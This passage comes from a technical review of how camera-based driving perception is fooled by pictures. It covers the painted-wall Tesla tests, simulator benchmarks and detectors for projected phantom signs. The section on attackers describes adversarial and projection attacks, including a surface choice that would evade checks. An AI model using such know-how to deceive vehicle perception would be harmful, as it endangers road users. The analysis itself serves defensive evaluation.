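van Dijk and de Croon left open whether other networks work the same way. Later studies suggest that newer ones also depend on the surroundings and on what a surface shows. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) compares full views of nearly flat surfaces that carry optical illusions with views in which the context has changed, and reports that the change makes the false depth unstable. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) tested 11 networks that estimate distance in metres. On four recordings of surfaces with posters, they underestimated distance in 43 of 44 cases, typically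 by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Recordings of similar surfaces without print showed no such consistent error.

The posters barely changed the estimated shape of the scene, so almost all of the error was in scale. A wall 20 metres away would seem to be 9 to 11 metres away, which would make a car brake too early. The recordings with and without posters were separate, so something other than the print may have contributed to the error.

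### Prints, screens and glass

Yao and colleagues compared single-image and two-image networks on the same pictures. Their dataset has almost 3,000 scenes and about 200,000 images, and covers five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, pictures on paper, videos on screens, holograms, and mirrors or other reflective objects. Most of it is training data from web videos and video generators, with artificial second views. The real test data has 617 stereo frames from 72 scenes, with reference distances from a LiDAR depth camera. It includes only paintings, paper pictures and screens, so they used another dataset, Booster, for glass and other reflective surfaces.

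The table gives disparity errors. The columns for pictures and transparent surfaces come from different datasets, so the errors are best compared within each column.

| Network | Input | Pictures: average error | Pictures: pixels wrong by more than 5 | Transparent surfaces: pixels wrong by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 5.8 pixels | 30.6% | 50.9% |
| Metric3D, scale corrected | One image | 5.7 pixels | 40.4% | 47.6% |
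| Depth Pro, scale corrected | One image | 4.4 pixels | 24.7% | 40.4% |
| DUSt3R | Several views | 6.7 pixels | 36.6% | 50.2% |
| VGGT | Several views | 6.2 pixels | 37.2% | 55.8% |
| Selective-RAFT | Stereo pair | 1.6 pixels | 2.6% | 49.6% |
| MochaStereo | Stereo pair | 1.8 pixels | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Yao and colleagues' combined method | Stereo pair | 1.8 pixels | 3.6% | 36.5% |

On pictures, the single-image networks made large errors about ten times as often as the stereo networks. They did so even where the researchers had corrected their overall scale using the true distances, which a car would not have. Without this correction, Metric3D and Depth Pro had average errors above 12 pixels.

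The results for DUSt3R and VGGT are more worrying for driving, because these networks can compare views yet did no better than the single-image networks. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards monocular cues. A second viewpoint evidently does not help much if a network has learned to rely on appearance.

Glass and mirrors cause the opposite problem for stereo. Points on a poster match at the distance of the paper, but points in a mirror match at the distance of the reflected scene, behind the glass. MochaStereo made large errors on 45.8% of pixels on transparent surfaces, compared with 8.3% elsewhere in the same dataset. A single-image network could recognise a mirror or window from its frame, but the results only weakly support this, since Depth Anything V2 was slightly worse than MochaStereo on transparent surfaces.

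*Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same images, separates errors by kind of picture, which Yao and colleagues do not. The study tested 12 versions of recent monocular networks on 404 of the images and counted a network as fooled if its median relative error was larger inside the picture than outside.

| Kind of picture | Images | Average share fooled | Range across networks |
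|---|---|---|---|
| Printed sheet on a table | 88 | 47.2% | 30.7% to 75.0% |
| Poster beside an object | 119 | 59.1% | 47.9% to 73.9% |
| Monitor in the frame | 98 | 11.7% | 1.0% to 44.9% |
| Monitor filling the frame | 99 | 11.5% | 0% to 97% |

Larger networks were not reliably better. Depth Pro, with 952 million weights, was fooled on 27.5% of the images, and the smallest Depth Anything V2, with about 25 million, on 28.2%. The largest Depth Anything V2 was fooled more often than the smallest, although its median error on pictures was lower in another of the team's tests. The definition of "fooled" may explain this, because a network that is more accurate on the surroundings has to meet a stricter standard inside the picture.

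In that other test, Karim and colleagues compared each network's estimate with a flat plane extended from the picture's surroundings. The two were within 2% of each other in 957 of 1,620 cases, so Yao and colleagues' statement that monocular networks are consistently misled is too strong for these newer networks. However, an error rate of about four in ten would still be far too high for a car.

Karim and colleagues also found a fault in the reference data. It placed the screens of the monitors in the frame about 2.9 pixels of disparity nearer than the stereo images did, so they rebuilt it. The same fault may have made stereo look worse in Yao and colleagues' results. On those screens, a perfect stereo network would be scored as wrong by more than 2 pixels but usually not by more than 3. Selective-RAFT's share of wrong pixels fits this pattern, falling from 23.5% at the 2-pixel threshold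 to 12.7% at the 3-pixel threshold. The fault should have little effect on the 5-pixel results in the table above.

The short test distances are a bigger limitation. Depth Anything V2's average relative error of 14% and root-mean-square error of 0.15, presumably in metres, imply that most surfaces in the real test were only about a metre away. The stereo camera's baseline is 63 millimetres, so with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a surface one metre away would have a disparity of 63 pixels, and one 30 metres away only about 2. The results show that stereo networks can ignore what a picture depicts, but give little indication of how far away they could do so on a road.

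### What a second view adds

Karim and colleagues used a second photograph, taken from a new position, to check the single-image estimate. Their software predicts how that photograph should look if the estimated depth is right and how it should look if the region is flat, then keeps whichever prediction is closer to the actual photograph. With typical camera movements of 20 centimetres, this cut the median distance error from 4.35% to 2.98%, although it made 9.3% of cases worse.

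The check was less successful at deciding whether a region was a picture. Of the 663 cases where the two predictions differed in depth by more than 2%, it correctly chose the flat surface in 64.4% and wrongly chose the depicted scene in the rest. People had already marked every region in this test as a picture, so the test could not measure how often the check would mistake a real object for a picture. With only the stereo camera's 63-millimetre baseline, the check gave no answer in 69.8% of cases.

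### Combining both kinds of depth

Yao and colleagues try to get the benefits of monocular and stereo estimation by combining them. Their method takes a stereo pair and works as follows:

1. A stereo network matches the two images, starting from a disparity of zero and refining it repeatedly.
2. Depth Anything V2 estimates relative distances from the left image. Some of its internal features also go to the stereo network.
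3. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text), receives the left image and both disparity maps. The prompt asks whether the scene contains transparent or reflective objects, such as mirrors or windows, and where they are.
4. Another network turns the model's internal features into a confidence map, which estimates where the stereo result is reliable.
5. The software scales and shifts the relative distances to fit the stereo result, relying mainly on areas of high confidence.
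6. A final network combines the two distance maps and the confidence map.

The prompt covers materials but not whether anything is a picture. For a matt poster, the right answer is that there is no glass, and the method should then rely on stereo. A screen or a glossy poster is harder because it is both reflective and a picture. If the confidence map marks it as unreliable for stereo, the method may fall back on the monocular estimate, which pictures distort. The published errors combine screens with paper and paint, so they do not show whether this happens.

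On glass, the combined method made large errors on 36.5% of pixels, compared with 45.8% for the best stereo network. The vision-language model seems to help, because a simpler combination without it was off by more than 2 pixels at 68.5% of pixels on transparent surfaces, compared with 56.8% for the full method. On pictures, the combined method was slightly worse than the best stereo network, so a developer concerned only with posters and painted walls would do better to use stereo alone.

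Training took almost 20 days on four H100 processors. *The 3D Mirage* criticises the method's heavy computation, which it attributes mainly to the vision-language model. A machine-written summary of Yao and colleagues' paper gives a running time of 4.77 seconds per image pair, compared with 0.87 seconds for stereo. If the unconfirmed 4.77-second figure is right, a car at 50 km/h would travel 66 metres before the result was ready.

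### How 3D detectors place an object

A 3D detector outputs a box in space, with a position, size and orientation, instead of a rectangle in the image. According to *CrossRay3D* (2025), early camera-only versions were ordinary detectors with extra outputs for depth, size and orientation. Such a detector can learn the usual size of each class and infer distance from an object's height in the image. It could therefore mistake a billboard figure twice life size for a real person at half the billboard's distance.

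Later detectors combine images from several cameras in a top-down map, often called a bird's-eye view. In the "lift-splat" design, a network estimates how likely each part of an image is to lie at each of many distances. The software spreads that part's features along the line of sight in those proportions and adds them up in the cells of the map. A final network finds objects in the map. *Extending Large Vision-Language Model for Diverse Interactive Tasks in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that training the depth estimates against LiDAR points can improve these detectors. The car still needs only cameras after training, but depth estimates from a single image remain vulnerable to convincing pictures.

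DETR3D instead starts with candidate points in space, finds where each would appear in the images, and collects the features there. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, explains that designs of this kind avoid an explicit depth estimate but may lose geometric accuracy. From a single camera, such a detector collects the same features for points 20 and 40 metres away on the same line of sight, so it still has to infer the distance from appearance.

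A second camera can resolve this only where its view overlaps the first camera's. Surround cameras point in different directions, and *MonoPlace3D* (2025) notes that their images overlap mostly at the edges. An object in the middle of the front camera's image may therefore have no second view, unless the car also has a forward stereo pair.

*MonoPlace3D* pasted flat renderings of cars into individual training images, outside the areas where camera views overlap, and trained DETR3D to detect them as real cars. DETR3D's score on real scenes rose from 0.434 to 0.451, on a scale where 1 is best. No other camera saw those areas, so there was little geometry to check, and the flat renderings could serve as useful examples of solid cars. The experiment did not test whether the detector would detect a printed car on a street as a real one.

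Many newer detectors also combine several frames, which can provide motion parallax. But parallax is weakest straight ahead, and DUSt3R and VGGT show that a network given several views may still estimate the depth of the pictured scene instead of the flat surface showing it. Developers would have to test whether a detector uses the change between frames to judge depth or mainly to track moving objects.

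There is little direct evidence on whether 3D detectors mistake plain pictures for objects. Yao and colleagues ran one detector, YOLO3D, on their real images and concluded that illusions seriously affect it, but they show only example images and give no error rate. Research on multi-camera detectors has focused on optimised patterns. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), for example, computes vehicle textures that mislead such detectors from several views. Published figures for how often multi-camera 3D detectors accept pictures as real objects are hard to find.

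### Predicting which space is filled

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes, and a network estimates whether each cube is filled, regardless of what fills it. Some versions also assign each cube a class. Developers can make the training labels from LiDAR scans, which record a wall as a surface whether or not it is painted.

If a child is painted on a wall across the road, an occupancy network can mark the wall as filled space without classifying the child as real or painted. If the network divides space into cubes half a metre wide, a person and a cardboard cut-out may fill the same cubes, so occupancy alone would not tell them apart. The filled cubes would still be a reason for the car to stop in either case.

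A camera-only network can misjudge which cubes are filled. If it places image features using the same single-image depth estimates as a lift-splat detector, it can put the features of a road painted on a wall in cubes far behind the wall. It may then mark the cubes where the wall stands as empty. Correct LiDAR labels penalise that mistake during training, but painted walls are as rare in LiDAR recordings as in any others.

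## Will a driving system stop for a wall painted like a road?

In YouTube videos made in March 2025, one Tesla drove through a wall showing a picture of a road, and another stopped for such a wall. In a later simulator study, every driving model examined closely failed the same test, including one with LiDAR. But those models also failed at a plain brick wall, so the picture is only part of the explanation.

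### Mark Rober's test

Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, compared a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot with a Lexus test vehicle that used a LiDAR from Luminar. Electrek's *Everyone’s missing the point of the Tesla Vision vs. LiDAR* lists six tests. In each, the car had to react to a child dummy that was standing in the road, running into the road, in fog, in rain, in front of bright lights, or behind a wall with a picture of a road on it.

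The Lexus stopped for the polystyrene foam wall, but the Tesla drove through it at about 40 miles per hour and hit the dummy behind it. Rober said the Tesla did this "without even a slight tap on the brakes" (quoted in George, 2025, *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)*).

Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software. This is a fair criticism of the title, "Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?", but Rober names Autopilot in the video's first line. Electrek points out that many more Teslas have Autopilot than FSD, which makes Autopilot reasonable to test. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* adds that Rober used an older version, so the result gives no direct evidence about Tesla's newest software at the time.

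Others claimed that Autopilot was off when the car hit the wall. Rober then published the raw footage and said that the system had disengaged 17 frames before impact, without his feet touching the pedals. The disengagement makes little difference to the result. Even at 24 frames per second, 17 frames last only 0.7 seconds, and a car at 40 miles per hour covers about 13 metres in that time. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop from that speed, so a system that was going to stop for the wall would have been braking before it disengaged.

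Autopilot has disengaged in other crashes too. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* cites an investigation by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, into Teslas that hit emergency vehicles. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* mentions concerns that Tesla does this to evade blame. That would do little to help Tesla, because crashes within five seconds of Autopilot being active still count as Autopilot crashes. Electrek calls the behaviour shady, but suggests that the software detected the collision too late and disengaged instead of braking.

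The video's editing is a more serious problem. According to a viewer quoted in Tesla North's *Busted* (2025), Rober engaged Autopilot at 39 miles per hour in the video, but at 42 miles per hour and much closer to the wall in the raw footage. Rober replied that he had combined several takes to keep the video compelling. If he engaged Autopilot late in the run that ended in the crash, the software had less time to detect the wall than it appears to have in the video.

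Luminar's part in the test also drew criticism. The company provided the Lexus and later promoted the video, and its share price rose 65% in the following week. Tangermann reports that the YouTuber Kevin Paffrath alleged that Luminar had paid Rober. The podcast Jawbreaker says that Rober denied foul play, and none of this coverage offers evidence of a payment. Luminar's interest is a good reason to be cautious about the choice of tests, since fog, heavy rain and a painted wall all favour LiDAR, but it does not explain why the Tesla failed to brake.

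### Kyle Paul's repeat

Later that month, another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, ran the test with FSD switched on for every attempt. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that Paul used two cars on a closed course. A Model Y with Tesla's HW 3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2 did not detect the wall on any attempt, and Paul had to brake each time. A Cybertruck with the newer HW 4 showed the wall on its screen early and stopped by itself, and did so again when Paul repeated the run.

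The Model Y's failure answers part of the objection to Rober's test, because it shows that at least one version of FSD also fails. The Cybertruck stopped for the painted wall without LiDAR or radar, so cameras alone can be enough. This is consistent with the geometry, which makes such a wall much easier to detect than a cardboard pedestrian.

Tangermann's *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall* quotes Paul describing the Model Y's display as he crept towards the wall after braking. The display began to respond to the car's shadow on the wall, and showed the wall itself only when the car was almost touching it. This suggests that the software had not detected a surface there, although a dashboard display may leave out things that the driving software uses.

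| | Rober's Tesla | Paul's first car | Paul's second car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Model Y | Model Y | Cybertruck |
| Software | Autopilot, an older version | FSD 12.5.4.2 | FSD 13.2.8 |
| Computer | Unreported | HW 3 | HW 4 |
| Wall | Free-standing foam | Supported by a truck | Supported by a truck |
| Result | Drove through | Driver braked every time | Stopped every time |

It is unclear whether the newer software explains the Cybertruck's success, because too many things changed at once. HW 4 cars have cameras that pick up more detail, and version 13 can process their video at full resolution, so the Cybertruck may have detected print texture or an edge that the Model Y missed. The Cybertruck's shape also puts its cameras in different positions, so the painted horizon may have lined up with the real one only for the Model Y. The sun would also have moved between the runs, which matters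 if a shadow on the wall can reveal it.

Testing a Model Y with HW 4 would remove the difference in vehicle shape. The website Supercar Blondie says that Paul tested a 2024 Model Y with HW 4 and version 13, and that it stopped repeatedly. If so, the Cybertruck's shape was not the reason for its success. However, the site may have confused the cars, because it describes this test as the first part of the experiment, while Dnistran says the first part was the failed runs with HW 3. Even a confirmed result would not separate the effects of the cameras, the computer and the software.

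There were also too few runs to estimate how often either system fails. For example, if the Cybertruck stopped five times out of five, its failure rate could still be high. A car that failed on 45% of approaches would still stop five times in a row about one time in 20.

Tesla has since released version 14 of FSD. No one appears to have published a test of it against a painted wall, though amateur videos are easy to miss.

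### Fail2Drive: the same roads with and without a surprise

In a simulator, researchers can repeat a crash on the same road as often as they like. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, with an average length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic, but one is an ordinary CARLA route and the other adds one of 17 kinds of unfamiliar scene, such as an animal crossing the road or a wall across it. The tests are closed-loop, meaning the model's driving decisions affect its later inputs.

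Gerstenecker and colleagues report two measures from an earlier benchmark. The driving score starts from the share of the route that the car completes and falls with each infraction, such as a collision. The success rate is the share of runs that the car finishes without an infraction. They combine these into a harmonic mean:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR),

where DS is the driving score and SR is the success rate, both out of 100. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. In particular, it is zero whenever the success rate is zero, even if the car drove most of each route correctly.

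They tested seven learned models, each with three random seeds. The table gives harmonic means for all ordinary and altered routes, then for two categories of altered route. "Behaviour" covers scenes that call for an unusual response, such as waiting at a blocked road, and "Robustness" covers distractions that the car should ignore.

| Model | Input | Ordinary routes | Altered routes | Behaviour | Robustness |
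|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | 22.1 | 42.8 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.9 | 66.3 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.5 | 48.5 | 35.4 | 66.0 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 42.6 | 82.3 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 31.2 | 86.8 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 80.8 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 93.7 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 86.4 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 82.9 |

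All seven systems did worse on the altered routes, by an average of 16.3%. The routes were still drivable, since a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true state scored 94.6 on them after the researchers extended it to handle the new scenes.

### Why every model failed at the wall

In the Wall scenario, a large wall blocks the road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the wall. Four of the five cases show a photograph of a road on the wall, and the fifth shows bricks. The four models that did best on ordinary routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0) all scored around 100 on the matching routes without a wall and 0 with the wall.

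The picture did affect at least some of the driving. At one wall, SimLingo planned a path along the photographed road and correctly identified a vehicle in the photograph. Rober tried to provoke the same mistake in the Tesla. At another wall, SimLingo reacted to the obstacle but crashed when it tried to change lanes to avoid it.

However, a score of 0 means that the models never succeeded at the brick wall either. PlanT 2.0 is even clearer evidence that something else was wrong, because it receives a list of objects and their positions instead of camera images, so a photograph could not have deceived it. The paired design cannot separate the effect of the picture from that of the wall, since the ordinary route has no wall. A better comparison would put a blank wall and a pictured road at the same place, which the team's scenario-building tools should make possible.

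TransFuser++ failed although its LiDAR measured the wall. LiDAR provides distances, but the network still has to learn how to respond to them. Gerstenecker and colleagues say that the training scenes contain only obstacles that a car can get past. A model trained to copy good driving in those scenes has no examples of stopping and waiting for an obstacle to go away.

Several other scenes support this explanation. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, TransFuser++ lost 26.7% of its score and PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5%. In one case TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to drive at full speed. When unfamiliar but plainly visible obstacles were in the lane, no model in the detailed analysis scored above 22.78.

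Some models had learned to respond more to the signs around an obstacle than to the obstacle itself. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at a standard construction site and 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ had the reverse problem, scoring 33.15 at the standard site and 0 without the main warning sign. These models seem to have learned how CARLA's designers arrange roadworks, which would not help at a painted wall.

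None of this transfers directly to a commercial car. CARLA's graphics are only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to the simulator. Tesla's software and training data also differ from those in the study. But the study gives a second possible explanation for why a car drives into a painted wall. The car may not have learned to stop for unfamiliar obstacles of any kind.

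### Pictures of a child and a red light

Fail2Drive also tests for false alarms. Its ImageOnObject scene puts a flat image of a child, in one of two sizes, or of a red traffic light on an advertisement or bus stop beside the road. The car should drive on as if the image were not there.

The supplement describes this scene but gives no separate score for it, so it doesn't show how often the models treated the child or the light as real. The closest result is for the robustness category, which also includes roadworks in other lanes, harmless objects near the road and crowds on the pavement. The models did better in this category than in any other. Compared with the matching ordinary routes, TransFuser++ lost 2.2%, SimLingo lost 5.9% and PlanT 2.0 lost 13.7%, while HiP-AD improved by 4.1%.

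These small losses roughly limit how large the problem can be. If the five kinds of scene have equal weight, failing every picture route would have lowered TransFuser++'s score by nearly 20 points, and it fell by only about two. But the score is a poor measure of false alarms, because a car that brakes sharply for a poster and then drives on can still finish its route without a collision. SimLingo's average speed fell by about 10% across the category, so it reacted to something, though not necessarily the pictures.

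A model might also ignore the child because it learned to recognise people from CARLA's own pedestrian figures, and a printed child may not look enough like them. Resemblance affected HiP-AD's detections, as it was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if the animal had clearly visible, humanlike legs. A model that ignores an unfamiliar-looking child on a poster may therefore not have recognised that the child is a picture, and might ignore an unfamiliar-looking real child too.

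### Newer models on the same benchmark

Later models have raised the overall score. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on Fail2Drive, including the model it introduces, which adds to SimLingo a small network that decides when to generate text before driving.

| Model | Input | Ordinary routes | Altered routes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
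| AlignDrive | Cameras | 75.2 | 65.5 | 12.9% |
| BLUE | Camera | 84.8 | 65.6 | 22.7% |
| BevAD | Cameras | 85.3 | 74.9 | 12.2% |
| TFv6 | Camera and LiDAR | 91.7 | 74.8 | 18.4% |
| BridgeDrive | Camera and LiDAR | 93.3 | 78.3 | 16.0% |

BridgeDrive scores highest on altered routes, but its score drops from ordinary routes by almost the same percentage as TransFuser++'s. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from better driving in general rather than better handling of surprises. BevAD, which uses only cameras, does about as well on altered routes as TFv6, which also uses LiDAR.

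Ling and colleagues do not give separate results for the Wall scenario in this comparison, and the overall scores don't show whether any of these models stopped. If the five wall cases are among the 100 altered routes, a model could crash at every wall and still succeed on 95% of routes. BridgeDrive succeeded on 75%, so it could have failed at all five walls.

### Seeing a hazard and braking for it

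A model might also fail to stop for a wall because it detects the obstacle but does not brake hard enough. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by inserting easily visible obstacles into real driving scenes. Each edit put a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car in the vehicle's path, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. An ordinary detector found the objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images.

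The team gave six driving models both versions of each scene and compared the paths the models planned. Four of the models build on networks trained on images and text, and the other two on networks that generate video. A plan counted as safe if it kept the car on the drivable surface and avoided any collision that would be the car's fault. The team measured the reaction by counting how many more plans were safe when the object was visible than when it was not.

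The table shows the gain, in percentage points, when the car would have reached the object in two seconds.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Stopping was usually possible. None of the cars was travelling faster than 40 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 22 metres in two seconds and can stop in about 8 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The two Alpamayo models received unfamiliar camera inputs in these scenes, so the table may understate their ability. In scenes closer to its training data, Alpamayo 1.5 gained 35.7 points for a standing pedestrian, but about 62% of its plans were still unsafe.

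The Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they plan a path. When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the explanation usually mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing down or stopping, but the planned path mostly did not slow the car enough to avoid a collision. Both models still collided in most cases when the researchers supplied an explicit instruction to stop immediately.

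The experiment was open-loop, so the car never moved along its planned path and a model had no chance to react a moment later. The inserted objects also do not look fully real. Still, the results make a crash into a painted wall harder to interpret, because a car can recognise an obstacle and hit it anyway. Paul's Model Y probably failed to recognise the wall, since the wall did not appear on its display.

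Braking was fairly easy to teach. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, using edited scenes where it should brake. They also included scenes with the same objects safely out of the way, so the model would not learn to brake whenever an image looked edited. After 276 training steps, the model's average gain rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while its score on ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. It also braked for animals, which were not in this training data, and for stationary vehicles in unedited images.

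Similar training might help the models that drove into Fail2Drive's brick wall, but a wall painted like a road could be harder. The researchers did not retrain the part of ReCogDrive that interprets images, and they suggest that it already recognised when the path was blocked. Better braking will not help if that part of a model mistakes the wall for open road.

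## Can software check whether a detected object is a picture?

A driving system can pass every object its detector reports to a second program, which checks whether the object is real. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University have published two such checks that need only a camera. GhostBusters looks for projected road signs, and EyeDAS looks for people, animals and vehicles on billboards. In the researchers' own tests, both caught nearly every picture without rejecting a real object. But each test covered a narrow range of pictures, and EyeDAS did much worse on types of object missing from its training data. Like PercepGuard, neither check can help when a detector misses a painted wall.

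### Four small networks and a combiner

The team behind GhostBusters compared hundreds of phantoms with images of real objects and listed seven features that can give a phantom away: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, light and depth. As Nassi and colleagues describe it, GhostBusters uses the last four, with a small neural network for each. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), a patent application for the same design, explains what each network receives:

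- The context network receives the area around the sign, about a ninth of the whole frame, with the sign itself blanked out. It estimates whether a sign belongs in that place.
- The surface network receives a close crop of the sign in colour, which may show bricks or leaves through the projection.
- The light network receives a close crop that keeps only the brightness of each pixel. A projected sign is often brighter than a painted one would be.
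- The depth network receives an image of how the scene moved between two video frames.

A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision. It uses numbers from a late layer of each of the other four networks rather than their yes-or-no answers, which hold less detail. On 90% of the samples, at least one of the four networks disagreed with the others.

The team could have trained a single network on the cropped sign instead. They argue that such a network would rely on the most obvious feature, probably brightness, and fail when that feature was missing.

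When the combiner identifies a phantom, it sends a warning to the driving software, which then chooses what to do.

### How one camera supplies the depth image

The depth network takes as input optical flow, an estimate of how far and in what direction each point in the image has moved since the previous frame. The software turns the flow into a colour image, where hue shows direction and brightness shows distance, so that an ordinary image network can process it.

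A car that films 30 frames per second at 50 km/h travels 0.46 metres between frames. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign on a post 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves 1.6 pixels in the image from one frame to the next. A building 60 metres away that appears right beside the sign moves 0.8 pixels, so the flow image changes abruptly at the sign's outline. If somebody projects the sign onto the building, the sign and the wall around it move together and the abrupt change disappears.

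This is motion parallax, but the network never calculates a distance. The software scales the brightness of every flow image so that the fastest-moving point is always the brightest, which removes the actual speeds and leaves only the pattern. Real signs are flat too, so the useful part of the pattern is the gap in depth between the sign and its surroundings. A real sign bolted to a wall has almost no gap. The researchers acknowledge that flat objects are an exception for the depth network and rely on the other three networks in those cases.

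### What the 99.4% measures

The researchers filmed real signs with a dash-cam while driving around city streets at night. For phantoms, they projected 40 kinds of traffic sign onto nine surfaces and drove past those. An existing sign detector found the signs in both sets of video. The researchers used 20,432 of these images for training and 5,108 for testing. They used another 20,658 images of places with and without signs for the context network.

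Nassi and colleagues reported a true positive rate of 0.994 at a false positive rate of zero. The patent application shows that phantoms are the positive class, so the picture acceptance rate was 0.6% and the real-object rejection rate was zero. The team also tested GhostBusters on the output of seven sign detectors. Without it, between 81.2% and 99.7% of phantoms got through, and with it, fewer than 1% did on average.

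The result of zero real signs rejected is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the threshold on the test images so that no real sign would exceed it. They measured the 99.4% at that threshold. On new streets, GhostBusters might flag some real signs at the same threshold. Even if the researchers had fixed the threshold beforehand and all 5,108 test images had shown different real signs, a result of zero would still be compatible with rejecting one real sign in about 1,700. Many of the images must also be successive frames of the same sign, so there are far fewer independent cases.

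The task may also have been easier because the real signs and the phantoms came from different drives. A network could have learned differences between the two recordings as well as between paint and projected light. The researchers partly guarded against this by including phantoms on surfaces that were not in the training set.

A larger limitation is that all the phantoms were traffic signs projected at night. The training data contained no posters, television screens or pedestrians, although the patent application also claims the method for pedestrians and vehicles. A sign printed in an advertisement has a smooth surface and reflects light much as a real sign does, so two of the four networks might detect nothing unusual about the stop sign on the school-bus billboard.

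### Which networks do the work

The patent application gives the share of phantoms that different combinations of networks caught, each with its threshold set so that it flagged no real signs.

| Networks | Phantoms caught |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Context and light | 22.1% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
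| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |
| One network for everything | 90.6% |

The full committee does best, but removing the context network lowers its rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is at most about five images. The result for one network trained on everything is uncertain, since the team has elsewhere given it as 97.6%. If that figure is right, the committee's advantage is 1.8 points instead of 8.8.

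Surface alone catches 79.6% of phantoms, but surface with light catches none, probably because the threshold must not reject any real sign. A single real sign with an extreme score can push the threshold above the scores of all the phantoms. Since one image can change a result this much, the small differences near the bottom of the table deserve little weight.

### Attackers who know about the check

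The team tested GhostBusters against eight published methods for computing adversarial examples, all of which use full knowledge of the network under attack. The committee was more accurate than its individual members by more than 50% on average. That supports combining several networks, but some of the members in the comparison were very weak. The share of attacks that still succeeded matters more to a carmaker.

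The researchers also give physical reasons why such attacks should be difficult. Headlights and daylight wash out a projection, and bricks and leaves distort it. An attacker can choose the pixels to project but has little control over how the surface appears to move as the car approaches.

These obstacles depend on where the attacker projects the sign. A blank white board on a post beside a junction would provide a smooth surface, a plausible setting and a gap in depth on every side. The phantom would then differ from a real sign mainly in its light, and checking light and context together caught only 22.1% of phantoms. The published surfaces may not have included such a board, which would make a better test than another computed pattern.

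### How EyeDAS measures change

EyeDAS, the check by Levy and colleagues, compares images of a detected object over time. The system tracks the object and crops it from frames 200 milliseconds apart, along with a little of the background. It can use up to five frames, but the main results use two. Four simple programs each measure one kind of change between the crops:

- The blur program maps how blurred each part of the crop is, then compares the maps.
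- The sharpness program gives each whole crop a single sharpness value and takes the difference.
- The colour program sorts the pixels into two groups of similar colour and measures how much the size of the larger group changes.
- The edge program maps the outlines in each crop and compares the maps.

A real object should produce larger changes. People and animals move, and the background behind them shifts as the car passes, while a poster and the board around it stay together. The four measurements go to a gradient-boosting classifier, a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on 150 real objects and 70 pictures, some of which were rotated copies. One aim of the method is to work with a small training set, because any one area may have few pictures to collect.

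When set to reject no real objects, EyeDAS reduced the share of pictures that the seven detectors accepted from 71–100% to 2.4%, or one of 42 pictures. As in the GhostBusters test, the researchers used the test results to find this setting, whereas a developer would have to choose it without knowing the results.

The table converts their results to the same two rates. The last column gives the picture acceptance rate at the setting that keeps every real object.

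| Method | Pictures accepted, default | Real objects rejected, default | Pictures accepted, no real object rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, one frame | 7.1% | 14.5% | 88.1% |
| VGG19, one frame | 14.3% | 10.7% | 90.5% |
| ResNet50, one frame | 28.6% | 23.4% | 100% |
| Plain difference between frames | 2.4% | 25.9% | 100% |
| EyeDAS | 0% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
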